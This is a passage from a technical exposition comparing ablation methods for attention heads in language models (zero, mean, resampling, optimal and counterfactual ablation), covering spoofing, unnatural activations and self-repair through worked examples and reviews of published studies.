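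Another argument concerns performance when a head is irrelevant. If the model is choosing between two answers, the head from the earlier example adds its 4 or 6 to the right one, and the rest of the model favours the wrong one by 4, then the normal logit difference is 0 or 2. Nothing about the prompt makes the larger value more useful.

| Run | Logit difference | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
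| Normal | 0 or 2 | 0.41 |
| Zero ablation | −4 | 4.02 |
| Mean ablation | 1 | 0.31 |
| Resampling | 0 or 2 | 0.41 |

The loss here is the negative log-probability of the right answer. Mean ablation lowers the loss below its normal value because it removes variation that was only noise. Resampling leaves the average loss unchanged, which is the correct result for the claim that it doesn't matter which prompt the head responds to. In general, if a head's output is statistically independent of the right answer and of everything else that reaches the later layers, resampling doesn't change any average measure of performance, whereas zero and mean ablation can.

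The table also shows a limit of resampling, which does not reveal that the model depends on the constant 5 this head supplies. Without that constant, the loss rises almost tenfold, so the resampling result would badly mislead someone deciding whether to delete the head.

A realistic replacement does not make the whole run realistic. The inserted output might represent Tuesday while the rest of the residual stream still represents Friday, a combination that may never have occurred in training. Inserting the wrong day can also push the model towards a wrong answer, which is a different harm from removing the right day. Li and Janson base their case for a fourth method, optimal ablation, on this distinction.

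### Studies in which the methods agree

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, compared mean and resampling ablation on one successor head in the language model Pythia-1.4B. A successor head raises the score of the next item in an ordered sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday". The researchers took 128 random 512-token passages from The Pile, a large text dataset, and found where ablating the head increased the model's loss. They then calculated how much of the total increase came from each kind of behaviour, including succession, completing acronyms and copying earlier words.

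They did this for the direct, indirect and total effects of the head. For mean ablation they used the average over the current batch, and for resampling they averaged the results of several draws. The shares for succession were:

| Effect | Mean ablation | Resampling ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38.2% | 33% |
| Indirect | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Total | 27% | 30% |

For the other behaviours, the shares of the total effect differed by about two points at most, so both methods support the same description of what the head does. They might still give different estimates of how important the head is, because the shares don't measure the size of the added loss. If resampling had doubled the added loss everywhere, every share would have stayed the same.

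Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared zero and mean ablation in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, which looked for small groups of heads that a model needs for one ability. Testing each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take 1,024 evaluations, so to find the heads for mathematics, they zeroed 100 random groups, each with about 2% of the heads, and used a regression to estimate how much each head mattered. The regression favours solutions in which most heads have no effect.

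They then ablated the five heads with the largest estimated effects:

| Ablation | GSM8K | Arithmetic | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −40.6 ± 6.8 | −60.2 ± 4.3 | −1.0 ± 0.8 |
| Mean | −36.3 ± 5.9 | −55.4 ± 9.4 | −1.0 ± 0.5 |

The figures are changes in accuracy in percentage points, with standard deviations across random seeds. The intact model scored 78.5% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. About nine-tenths of the drop in accuracy remained when the heads kept their average output, so most of it seems to come from losing information about the prompt. The differences between the methods are smaller than or similar to the spread across seeds.

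However, Bair and colleagues had selected these five heads using zero ablation. The comparison shows that heads with a large effect under zero ablation can also have a large effect under mean ablation, but not that a search with mean ablation would have found the same five. Bair and colleagues also don't state which prompts they averaged over, which makes the mean-ablation figures harder to interpret.

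Bair and colleagues also found a few "universal" heads whose removal damaged many abilities at once. Zero and mean ablation might give different results for one of these, head 31 in the first layer, which attends almost entirely to the special token at the start of the text. Zeroing this head lowered the average score on two coding benchmarks by 47.0 points. But the start token has the same value vector in every prompt, so the head's output must be close to constant, and mean ablation would barely change it. If mean ablation left the coding scores intact, that would show that the model relies on the head's constant output rather than on information about the prompt. Bair and colleagues tested the universal heads only with zero ablation.

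### Studies in which the methods differ

Zero and mean ablation can even show effects in opposite directions. Suppose a head outputs 4 or 6 equally often, and a later component passes that value on but caps it at 5. (An MLP can compute this as $5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(5 - s)$, where $s$ is the head's output.) The component's activation is normally 4 or 5, with an average of 4.5. Zeroing the head lowers the activation to 0. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its mean of 5, which raises the average activation by 11%. Resampling leaves the average at 4.5.

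This head's constant output drives the component, so a researcher who used only zero ablation might report that the head drives it. To claim that the component responds to information from the head, the researcher would need support from mean or resampling ablation. Here, both methods show that the average activation doesn't depend on the head receiving the right prompt.

Zero and mean ablation gave very different results when García-Carrasco and colleagues tried to extract small, working models from GPT-2 small. Their three tasks were IOI, completing a three-letter acronym, and giving a plausible end year for an event such as a war. Their program goes through the model from the last layer to the first, ablating each head in turn and measuring how much this increases the KL divergence from the original model's predictions. If the increase is below a threshold, the program permanently removes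 the head. It can treat MLPs in the same way.

The program deletes the weights of a removed head and, with mean ablation, keeps the head's average contribution as a bias. At the same threshold, mean ablation generally removed more of the model.

That result alone is unsurprising, because zero ablation usually causes a larger KL divergence, so more heads exceed the threshold. The relation between size and accuracy is better evidence, since it doesn't depend on using the same threshold for both. On the acronym task, zero ablation could shrink the model by at most about 20%, not counting the embeddings, before accuracy collapsed. Mean ablation shrank it by 33% with 100% accuracy on the validation set, keeping all the MLPs and only 2 of the 144 heads. When the program could also remove MLPs, mean ablation produced a model 66% smaller, with 3 heads, 6 MLPs and 83.6% accuracy. The results with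 zero ablation varied more from run to run, and the other two tasks showed a similar pattern.

García-Carrasco and colleagues attribute the difference to later layers being more likely to receive unfamiliar inputs when an earlier head outputs zero. In the acronym task, some heads outside the main circuit supply information about position. Replacing a head's output with its average at each position preserves that information, but zero ablation removes it, so the program has to keep those heads.

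García-Carrasco and colleagues may also have found a much larger gap than Bair and colleagues because they replaced more heads, up to 142 rather than five. The constants lost from each head can add up quickly, as in the example with five heads.

The small model still includes the average outputs of the other 142 heads, so its success doesn't show that those heads do nothing on this task. The averages come from prompts with the same template and may be of little use on other text. Some of the missing heads also belong to circuits that earlier researchers identified by hand. For IOI, the pruned model with all its MLPs kept about 57% of the known heads. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that some of the known heads it dropped mattered under resampling but can be replaced by an average.

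On the acronym task, replacing most heads' outputs with their averages raised the model's accuracy from about 91% to 99.9% over five runs. One would expect this if some of the heads' variation was noise for the task, as in the loss example.

*Thinking Sparks!*, by contrast, uses zero ablation for its main results. It studies heads that become active when a model is trained to reason, using competition mathematics and other benchmarks. In a pilot test on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, mean ablation of five such heads lowered the score on AMC, a set of competition problems, from about 60 to about 50. Mean ablation of five heads associated with the original model, before that training, had almost the same effect. The paper concludes that mean ablation distinguished too weakly between the two groups.

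The averages are doubtful in this setting because the prompts differ in length and content, and the same position may fall in the setup of an equation in one solution and in a check of the answer in another. But a similar drop for both groups of heads could be the correct result if the model needs information from both equally, so a method's ability to separate the groups isn't evidence that it measures their importance correctly.

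The zero-ablation results are also inconclusive. On AMC, zeroing the reasoning heads lowered the score from 66.2 to 59.0, and zeroing the heads of the original model lowered it further, to 53.0. Zeroing a third group, the heads active on trivia questions, lowered the score to zero on all four benchmarks, which suggests that the model could no longer produce usable text. Bair and colleagues saw failures of this kind after zeroing universal heads, when the model repeated a sentence or answered every coding question with the same program.

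*Thinking Sparks!* treats a large drop in performance after complete removal of the heads as evidence that the model needs them, but not as a faithful measure of their role in the mechanism. Complete removal is the relevant test for deciding which heads to delete.

### Different operations under one name

The term "mean ablation" doesn't fully specify an experiment, because the average may come from the task's own prompts, altered prompts, ordinary text or the current batch. Researchers may also use one average for the whole text or a separate one for each position. In the example with a reference average of 1, changing only the reference set multiplied the mean squared change by 17, so these details can matter more than the choice between mean and resampling ablation.

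Some papers also use "mean ablation" for an operation on attention weights, in which the head attends equally to every unmasked position. Suppose a head gives three tokens the weights 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, and their values are 1, 2 and 6. Its normal output is 5.1, and equal weights change it to 3. On another prompt, where the values are 4, 5 and 9, equal weights give 6. The output still depends on the prompt, so the experiment tests whether it matters where the head attends, not whether the model needs information from the head. A small effect could mean that the average of the values contains enough of the information the model needs.

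A description of resampling likewise needs to say where the donor prompts come from, how many draws were made, how the prompts line up, and whether several ablated heads share a donor. For all three methods, readers also need to know which positions the researcher ablated. The table assumes that the hook is placed correctly and that the reference prompts come from the same task as the test prompts.

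| Method | Value inserted | What it removes | What it keeps | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The head's average output and all information about the prompt | Nothing from the head | One ablated run per head and prompt | The loss of a constant can look like the loss of information |
| Mean | The head's average output over the reference set | The head's response to the individual prompt | The average, including anything the reference prompts share | As for zero, plus one pass over the reference set | The head may never output the average, and the result depends on the reference set |
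| Resampling | The head's output on a random reference prompt | The link between the head's output and the current prompt | The average and the normal range of outputs | One ablated run per draw, plus a normal run on each donor prompt | Single draws are noisy, and the inserted output can mislead later layers |

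## Lost information and misleading replacement values

Replacing a value removes the information it carried, and the replacement can also mislead the model, for example by indicating the wrong day of the week. Li and Janson define these two kinds of harm and propose a replacement value that minimizes the misleading effect.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson call an ablation total if the inserted value is statistically independent of the input and so carries no information about it. Zero and mean ablation are total because they insert constants, and resampling ablation is total because it chooses the donor prompt independently of the current one. Adding random noise to the head's output is only a partial ablation, because the result still includes the normal output.

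Every total ablation removes all the information a head's output carries about the prompt. Li and Janson call the harm from this loss "deletion". The inserted value can do further harm, which they call "spoofing", if it carries misleading information. Later layers may then treat the prompt as if it were a different one, or respond unpredictably because the inserted value conflicts with what the rest of the model has computed.

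Suppose a model chooses between two answers, each right on half the prompts. One head adds 2 to the logit difference in favour of the right answer, and the rest of the model adds 1. The head's average output favours neither answer, so zero and mean ablation both insert a neutral value.

| Run | Logit difference | Right answers | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | +3 | 100% | 0.05 |
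| Zero or mean ablation | +1 | 100% | 0.31 |
| Resampling ablation | +3 or −1 | 50% | 0.68 |

With resampling, the donor prompt's correct answer differs from the original prompt's half the time. The head then adds 2 to the wrong answer, and the logit difference becomes 1 − 2 = −1. The resampled model's average loss is 0.68, barely better than the 0.69 from random guessing, even though the rest of the model gets every answer right without the head. Resampling raises the loss by 0.63. Deletion accounts for 0.26 of this increase, the same amount as under zero or mean ablation, and spoofing accounts for the other 0.37.

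The average logit difference is +1 under all three ablations, so a paper that reported only this average would find no difference between them. The resampling result correctly measures what happens when the head responds to another prompt, but the fall from 100% to 50% does not measure how much accuracy depends on the head's information.

### A constant trained to minimise the loss

Optimal ablation replaces the head's output with whichever constant does the least damage. For any constant $a$, let

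$$g(a) = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X, a),\, \mathcal{M}(X)\big)\big]$$

be the average loss of the ablated model, measured against the original model's predictions. Li and Janson use KL divergence as the loss $\mathcal{L}$. The optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\, g(a).$$

No total ablation can have a lower average loss. A total ablation inserts some value $R$, possibly random, that is independent of the prompt $X$. Knowing that $R$ equals $a$ therefore says nothing about which prompt the model is processing, and the average loss given $R = a$ is just $g(a)$. Averaging over all the values that $R$ can take gives

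$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}_{\mathcal{A}}(X, R),\, \mathcal{M}(X)\big)\big] = \mathbb{E}_R\big[g(R)\big] \ge g(a^*),$$

because an average can't be lower than the minimum. The proof needs independence. If $R$ could depend on the prompt, it could equal the head's normal output every time, and the loss would be zero.

Neither the optimal constant $a^*$ nor any other total replacement carries information about the current prompt, so if another of these methods has a higher loss, Li and Janson attribute the whole excess to spoofing. Some spoofing may remain even with $a^*$, since every value the head could output may indicate a particular kind of input to later layers.

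In the example above, the optimal constant is the neutral value that zero and mean ablation already insert. But suppose a head outputs −3 or +3 and a later component uses only the absolute value. Mean ablation inserts 0, which changes the component's result from 3 to 0 on every prompt. The optimal constant, 3 or −3, leaves the result unchanged. The optimal loss gap is then zero, which is correct because only the sign of the head's output varies and the sign is unused. If the model's output is linear in the head's output and the loss is a squared distance, the optimal constant is the mean, under a mild independence condition. Li and Janson therefore describe optimal ablation as an extension of mean ablation to nonlinear models.

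The loss compares the ablated model with the original model rather than with the right answers, and this affects which constant training finds. In the earlier example, the head adds 4 or 6 to the right answer while the rest of the model favours the wrong one by 4. Training on the right answers would increase the constant without limit and make the ablated model far better than the original. With training on the original model's predictions, the best constant is about 4.8, close to the average of 5.

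Li and Janson train only the inserted constant and keep all the model's weights fixed. They start from the head's mean, run prompts through the original model with the constant inserted, and adjust it using the gradient of the loss. After training, a hook inserts the constant into the original model. The gradient is used only to choose the constant, not to measure its effect, so the ablation is still exact. If training stops short of the best constant, the measured loss gap on those prompts is larger than the gap the best constant would give.

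Li and Janson train a separate constant for each token position, except that positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt share a single constant and the first position again keeps its normal value. They insert the constant before the output projection, so each position in GPT-2 small needs 64 trained numbers instead of 768. This also prevents training from finding a vector that the head could never add to the residual stream.

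The best constant for one head depends on which other components are ablated, so testing a group of heads requires training their constants together. Retraining for each group is impractical when searching through thousands of possible groups.

### The comparison on GPT-2 small

Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs on the IOI task. They compared optimal ablation with the three methods from the previous section and with counterfactual ablation, which takes replacement values from a minimally changed version of the same prompt.

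| | Zero | Mean | Resampling | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss gap | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
| Optimal gap as a share of this gap, median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

The loss gap is the increase in loss from an ablation. For the median component, replacing the output with a trained constant gives a loss gap about two-thirds smaller than mean ablation, four-fifths smaller than resampling and nearly nine-tenths smaller than zero ablation. Under Li and Janson's definition, all of this difference is spoofing. For a typical component, most of the damage measured with the older methods therefore came from the inserted value rather than the missing information.

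Relative to the optimal gap, the resampling gap is about twice as large as the mean gap. Small, roughly linear effects would produce this factor of two, because KL divergence would then grow with the square of the change in the logits, and resampling doubles the mean squared change. Part of what Li and Janson call spoofing may therefore be the extra variation that a random donor adds.

The rank correlations compare how the methods order the 156 components. Optimal ablation's ranking is the closest to counterfactual ablation's, and zero ablation's is the furthest from it. Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation the best of the earlier methods where it is possible, so they take this agreement as support for their own. But they also argue that optimal ablation measures deletion better than counterfactual ablation, so the agreement can only show that the trained constants give a plausible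 ranking.

### Counterfactual ablation

For the IOI prompt about Mary and John, the counterfactual prompt might be "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Paul gave the apple to", which has the same structure but no repeated name. The researcher inserts the head's outputs on this prompt into the model's run on the original prompt, as in resampling ablation.

Most of the information in the inserted output is still correct, including the sentence's structure and the fact that a name should come next, so it conflicts less with the rest of the model than an output from an unrelated prompt would. However, the ablation is only partial, because the inserted value still depends on the original prompt through everything the two prompts share, and some of that shared information may help the model. The proof for total ablation therefore doesn't apply, and the loss gap could in principle be smaller than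 the optimal one.

On IOI the opposite happened for the components with the largest gaps. The average counterfactual gap was more than eight times the average optimal gap, but the two were nearly the same for the median component, so a minority of components must account for most of the difference. Li and Janson attribute the difference to spoofing, which is plausible for heads that carry names, since "Paul" is misleading information in a sentence about Mary and John.

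Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) supply a fixed counterfactual for every prompt in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They point out that the counterfactual largely defines the task. If it replaces one name with a random name, the test measures whether the model prefers the right name to a random one, not whether it produces the right name.

The size of the change to the prompt matters too, as Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. One can insert a head's counterfactual output into the original run, or insert its original output into the counterfactual run. Let $m(x, z)$ be the score when the model processes prompt $x$ with the head's output set to $z$, and let $x'$ and $z'$ be the counterfactual versions. The two measured effects are

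$$m(x, z) - m(x, z') \quad\text{and}\quad m(x', z) - m(x', z').$$

If a head's effect depends on other components, putting its counterfactual value into the original run can change the score by a different amount than putting its original value into the counterfactual run. Suppose the score is the head's value multiplied by another component's value, and both values are 3 on the original prompt and 1 on the counterfactual. Replacing the head's value with 1 in the original run lowers the score from 9 to 3, a drop of 6. Restoring it to 3 in the counterfactual run raises the score from 1 to 3, a rise of 2. The difference of 4 is the interaction between the two components. If both counterfactual values were 2, the interaction would be 1.

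In general, the interaction is at most the product of the size of the change in the head, the size of the change in everything that bypasses it, and a measure of how curved the later computation is. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this on IOI in GPT-2 small by ranking the heads in both directions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the counterfactual only swapped the names. With three new names, the correlation was 0.509, and it fell as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

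Li and Janson's IOI counterfactuals used three new names, so the ranking they used to judge the other methods depends heavily on the direction of the intervention. Optimal ablation's correlation of 0.907 with that ranking is therefore weaker support for the method than it first appears.

Li and Janson object to counterfactual ablation on practical grounds. The prompts must match token by token, and someone has to decide which information to change. This is easy for artificial sentences about Mary and John, but may be impossible for broader abilities such as writing a coherent paragraph. Training a constant requires only a set of prompts and the model's predictions on them.

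### What a trained constant can hide

A constant chosen for its low loss could reduce the loss by making the model work in a new way. Suppose a later component can compute the right answer by itself, but does so only when a head outputs 10, which never happens in a normal run. If training set the constant to 10, the ablated model would do well and the head would seem unimportant, even though the model relies on it in normal runs.

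Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms the model doesn't otherwise use. They doubt that this happens often on complex tasks, because a model that kept many unused ways of doing the same thing would waste capacity. Their loss measurements can't test this argument about what training is likely to produce, since the loss is low whether the replacement constant activates an unused mechanism or is harmless.

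The concern grows when researchers ablate many components at once to test a circuit, a small part of the model that is supposed to perform a task. Li and Janson looked for IOI circuits with 1,000 connections between components. Their best circuit under optimal ablation, which replaces everything else with trained constants, had a loss 62% lower than the best one under mean ablation and 88% lower than the best one under resampling. They also found that the IOI circuit Wang and colleagues had identified by hand was fairly close to the best possible for its size under optimal ablation, but far from it under the other methods. Because that circuit had been worked out with care, Li and Janson took this as a sign that the other methods had made it look worse than it was.

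Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested circuits on the prompts that the original model gets wrong. When trained constants replaced the activations outside the hand-identified circuit, the circuit chose the same name as the model on nearly all the prompts that the model answered correctly, but on only 10.0% of those the model got wrong. There are only two names to choose from, so the circuit answered the other 90% correctly, which made it more accurate than the model it was meant to explain.

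The model rarely makes errors on this task. In one of Zhang and colleagues' test sets, it made 225 in 26,000 prompts. Constants trained to reduce the average loss can therefore miss most of the errors with little effect on that loss, so a low loss gap doesn't show that the circuit still works as the original model does.

Other ablation methods have the same weakness. The same circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors with mean ablation and 40.6% with resampling from prompts with three new names. But resampling also made the circuit disagree with the model on about 9% of the correct answers, so some of the matching errors may have occurred because the circuit was less reliable overall. For a larger, automatically selected circuit, optimal ablation reproduced 44.0% of the errors, slightly more than mean ablation did. These experiments replace most of the model, whereas ablating one head with a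 trained constant leaves much less room for such changes.

### Unfamiliar combinations of activations

Ablation is often criticized for putting the model in a state that never occurs naturally. Li and Janson reply that nearly every intervention on an internal component does this. A network's activations are closely related, and the other neurons in a layer often determine a neuron's value almost exactly. Changing one component alone breaks these relationships.

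They therefore ask whether the unfamiliar state misleads later layers. If later layers respond to the inserted value just as they would to the original, the intervention does not spoof them, however unusual the combination is. But an intervention that produces a completely natural state can still spoof later layers if that state belongs to a different prompt.

Training the model to cope with missing heads could avoid spoofing. Dropout has a similar effect, because later layers learn to treat zero as "no information". But such training would produce a different model from the one under study. Li and Janson also expect it to spread the same work over many components, which would make the model harder to interpret.

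*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes harmless from harmful departures from the natural range of activations. A departure is harmless for many purposes if the later computation gives the same result with and without it. It is harmful, or "pernicious", if it activates a pathway that the model doesn't use on natural inputs.

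Their example is a tiny network that adds up three neurons to get a score and assigns an input to class A if the score is positive, and otherwise to class B:

$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third neuron is inactive on all four. Grant and colleagues add the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B activation. The score rises to 0.5, all of it from the third neuron, which plays no part in recognising class A naturally. The network now chooses class A, just as it would if the added vector carried the information that the network uses.

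In the same network, the average of the two class A activations is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). Its score is zero, so the network would assign it to class B. Similarly, even if several outputs all support one answer, mean ablation could insert their average and push the model towards another.

A harmful departure can also go unnoticed because it changes the output only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class and a context value to their network. The network normally chooses that class only when the context value exceeds 1, but after the intervention, 0.75 is enough. Someone who tested only contexts below 0.75 would not see the change.

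Whether a departure is harmful also depends on the claim. An unnatural pathway may be acceptable if a researcher claims only that a vector can control the output, but it undermines a claim about how the model normally works. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far an intervention moves activations from their natural range and testing it in several contexts, but they don't offer a general way to tell which departures are harmful.

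*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) follows both recommendations. It reports that its patches changed the distribution over the first generated token by a divergence of 0.003, compared with 0.236 for its main effect. It also notes that unchanged behaviour can't rule out a dormant change.

### Detecting harmful departures

One way to check whether a replacement value is misleading is to measure how far it lies from the component's normal values. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, does this with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the average in units of the normal spread in each direction. By default, the library flags values with a distance above 2. It labels a flagged value pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in scores, and harmless otherwise.

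This rule works badly for head ablation. If the 64 numbers in a GPT-2 head's output followed a normal distribution, a typical natural output would be at a distance of about 8 from the average, so the library would flag almost all of them. It would never flag mean ablation, because the average is at a distance of zero even if the head never outputs it. The second step is also doubtful, because removing an important head should have a large effect whether or not the inserted value is misleading.

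Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested distance measures on cases with a known answer. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were silent on every test prompt, so the models' behaviour didn't change, but an intervention could activate them. Running each intervention with the pathways on and off showed which successes depended on them. (An intervention succeeded if it changed the model's answer as intended, for example from "he" to "she".)

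A useful distance measure would give higher scores to successes that used a planted pathway than to genuine ones. Liu and Chen report how often each measure ranks a random pair, one success of each kind, in that order, where chance is 50%. On a task with gendered pronouns, the rate for distance to the nearest natural activation was only 21–46%, so the planted-pathway successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. Mahalanobis distance was inconsistent, with rates from 28% to 82% across models and tasks.

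Liu and Chen got better results by looking at later layers. They repeated each intervention while keeping every MLP neuron they monitored in those layers within the range it showed in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. This test scored 82–100% when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score fell to 39–70% on the three larger models. Comparing whole patterns of activity with natural ones helped in some cases, but no version of the test was reliable in every case.

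They also examined how trained interventions behave when a hidden pathway exists. Distributed alignment search trains a direction in activation space so that swapping values along it between two prompts changes the answer. On the pronoun task, 81–100% of its successes came mainly from the planted pathways when these pushed neurons out of range. Optimal ablation trains a constant for a different purpose, but it also searches for whatever value gives the desired output. Training may well find any unused mechanisms that exist, so Li and Janson's argument that models have few of them matters a good deal.

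In models without planted pathways, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of the successes from standard interventions relied on neurons outside their natural range. None did when the intervention replaced the entire residual stream at one position with its value from another prompt. The exception was a version of distributed alignment search that could not use the most obvious directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of its successes on a grammar task appeared to depend on unusual activity.

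In the models with planted pathways, the check caught 80–94% of misleading successes when single neurons left their natural range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unusual. The check also covers only MLP neurons at the last token position, so it would miss an ablation that made later heads attend to the wrong place. Keeping neurons within their natural range is also an intervention, and later components may compensate for it, making the measured dependence too large.

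## How other components compensate for an ablated head

As the early pruning experiments suggested, a head may contribute to the model's computation even if ablating it has little effect. Other components may already perform the same function, or they may change their behavior once the head is ablated.

### OR and AND

Suppose two heads have outputs $h_1$ and $h_2$, which both equal 1 when a sentence repeats a name, and a later MLP needs only one of these signals. The MLP could compute $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - h_1 - h_2)$, which equals 1 on such a sentence. Zeroing either head alone leaves the result at 1, but zeroing both lowers it to 0. Someone who ablated the heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters.

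If the MLP instead computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$, it needs both signals, so zeroing either head lowers its output from 1 to 0. Zeroing the other head as well has no further effect.

| How the MLP combines the heads | Effect of ablating head 1 | Effect of ablating head 2 | Effect of ablating both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
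| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The interaction between two heads is the effect of ablating both minus the sum of the effects of ablating each alone. If the interaction is positive, each head matters more once the other is ablated, and if it is negative, each matters less.

In these examples, neither head's output changes when the other is ablated. In other cases, a later component compensates by changing its output because the ablation has changed its input. Researchers call this self-repair. Heads in the same layer can't compensate for each other this way because they all take the same input, which the ablation leaves unchanged. The size of a single ablation effect doesn't distinguish redundancy from self-repair, but one can look for self-repair by comparing the outputs of later components with and without the ablation.

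### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

An early case came from Wang and colleagues' 2022 study of the IOI task in GPT-2 small. In the circuit they described, three "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the end of the prompt. When Wang and colleagues knocked out these heads, other heads that don't normally copy that name began to do so. They called these other heads "backup name movers".

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation for the knockouts and found the backups only because they removed the three name movers together. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, Wang's team counted eight heads as backups because each had a direct effect above 2% after the knockout, a threshold the team described as arbitrary. Only four of the eight behaved much like name movers.

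In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when one whole attention layer is ablated, others compensate. They studied a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model from Google DeepMind, using 1,209 prompts that ask for facts such as which sport a person plays. They ablated one layer at a time by resampling from 15 other prompts, and measured how much the score of the model's top token changed.

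For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect. It was expected to be at least as large, since removing a layer might also disrupt later computation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the top token, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed.

Late MLPs also compensated for the ablation. In the intact model they often lower the top token's score, and they lowered it less when an attention layer supporting that token was ablated. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At that rate, ablating a layer that directly contributed 2 to a logit would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

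For layer 23, a linear fit predicting the compensation for ablating the layer from its direct effect explained 92% of the variance. Nearly all of that compensation came from MLPs.

McGrath and colleagues use a small model to separate the two responses. One component outputs $x$, which normally equals some input $u$, and a later component adds $f$, so the final output is $y = x + f$. If $f = -x$, the later component always cancels the first one's contribution, and $y$ is 0 whether or not the first is ablated. If $f$ is normally 0 but becomes $u$ when $x$ is missing, $y$ is always $u$. Ablating the first component has zero total effect in both cases, even though it never affects the output in the first case and normally supplies all of it in the second.

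Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might cause backup behaviour, since randomly removing activations during training favours redundant components. Chinchilla shows backup behaviour despite being trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. But the Chinchilla results come from ablating whole attention layers, each containing many heads, so they don't show how much compensation follows the loss of a single head.

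### Self-repair after losing one head

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single heads on ordinary text. Their main experiment used Pythia-1B and 1 million tokens from its training dataset, The Pile. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text and recorded the change in the logit of the correct next token. They define

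$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and its replacement adds nothing. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. A negative value for a helpful head would mean that later components did worse as well, which Rushing and Nanda treat as breakage instead of repair.

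"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" reports self-repair when many later heads are ablated, across several model families and sizes. Since a head usually has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, the paper compares models on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect is highest. The repair is incomplete on average, so ablating these heads still lowers the correct token's logit somewhat.

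Compensation varies widely around these averages. For a single head in Pythia-410M, other components made up for almost none of the loss on some tokens and more than all of it on others, so that ablating the head improved the prediction. Head 14 of layer 20 had sizeable direct effects on many tokens, but these were not clearly related to the effects of ablating it. Researchers therefore can't correct a measured effect by assuming that the model always repairs a fixed share of the loss, such as 70%.

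### Compensation by normalisation

Some of the compensation comes from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. A helpful head usually writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing its contribution shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number $S'$, which enlarges the remaining contributions.

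For a head with no later heads or MLPs to respond to it, Rushing and Nanda show that the change in the correct logit is

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head directly adds 0.5 to it, and removing the head makes $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is $0.02 \times 15 = 0.30$ and the second is $1.02 \times (-0.5) = -0.51$, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, and the logit falls by 0.21.

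A logit difference is less sensitive to this. The same formula applies with the difference in place of the logit, so on an IOI prompt with a logit difference of 3.56, a ratio of 1.02 adds back only about 0.07.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. Much of the rest must come from later heads and MLPs. They traced self-repair in the MLPs to a few neurons that normally erase earlier contributions, and the neurons involved varied from prompt to prompt.

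The amount of rescaling also depends on the value that replaces the head's output. Rushing and Nanda tested a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest. The norm of the residual stream fell on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. For another last-layer head, zero ablation could even raise the correct token's logit when the head's direct effect was positive. In Pythia, a layer's attention and MLP read the same input, so only the final normalisation could respond to ablating these heads. Rushing and Nanda chose both heads as clear examples, and zero ablation is not always so extreme.

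It isn't clear why models repair themselves. Rushing and Nanda discuss an explanation they describe as speculative, the iterative inference hypothesis. It holds that each layer slightly improves the current prediction, so a later layer would do more when earlier layers had left more to do.

### Induction heads and their neighbours

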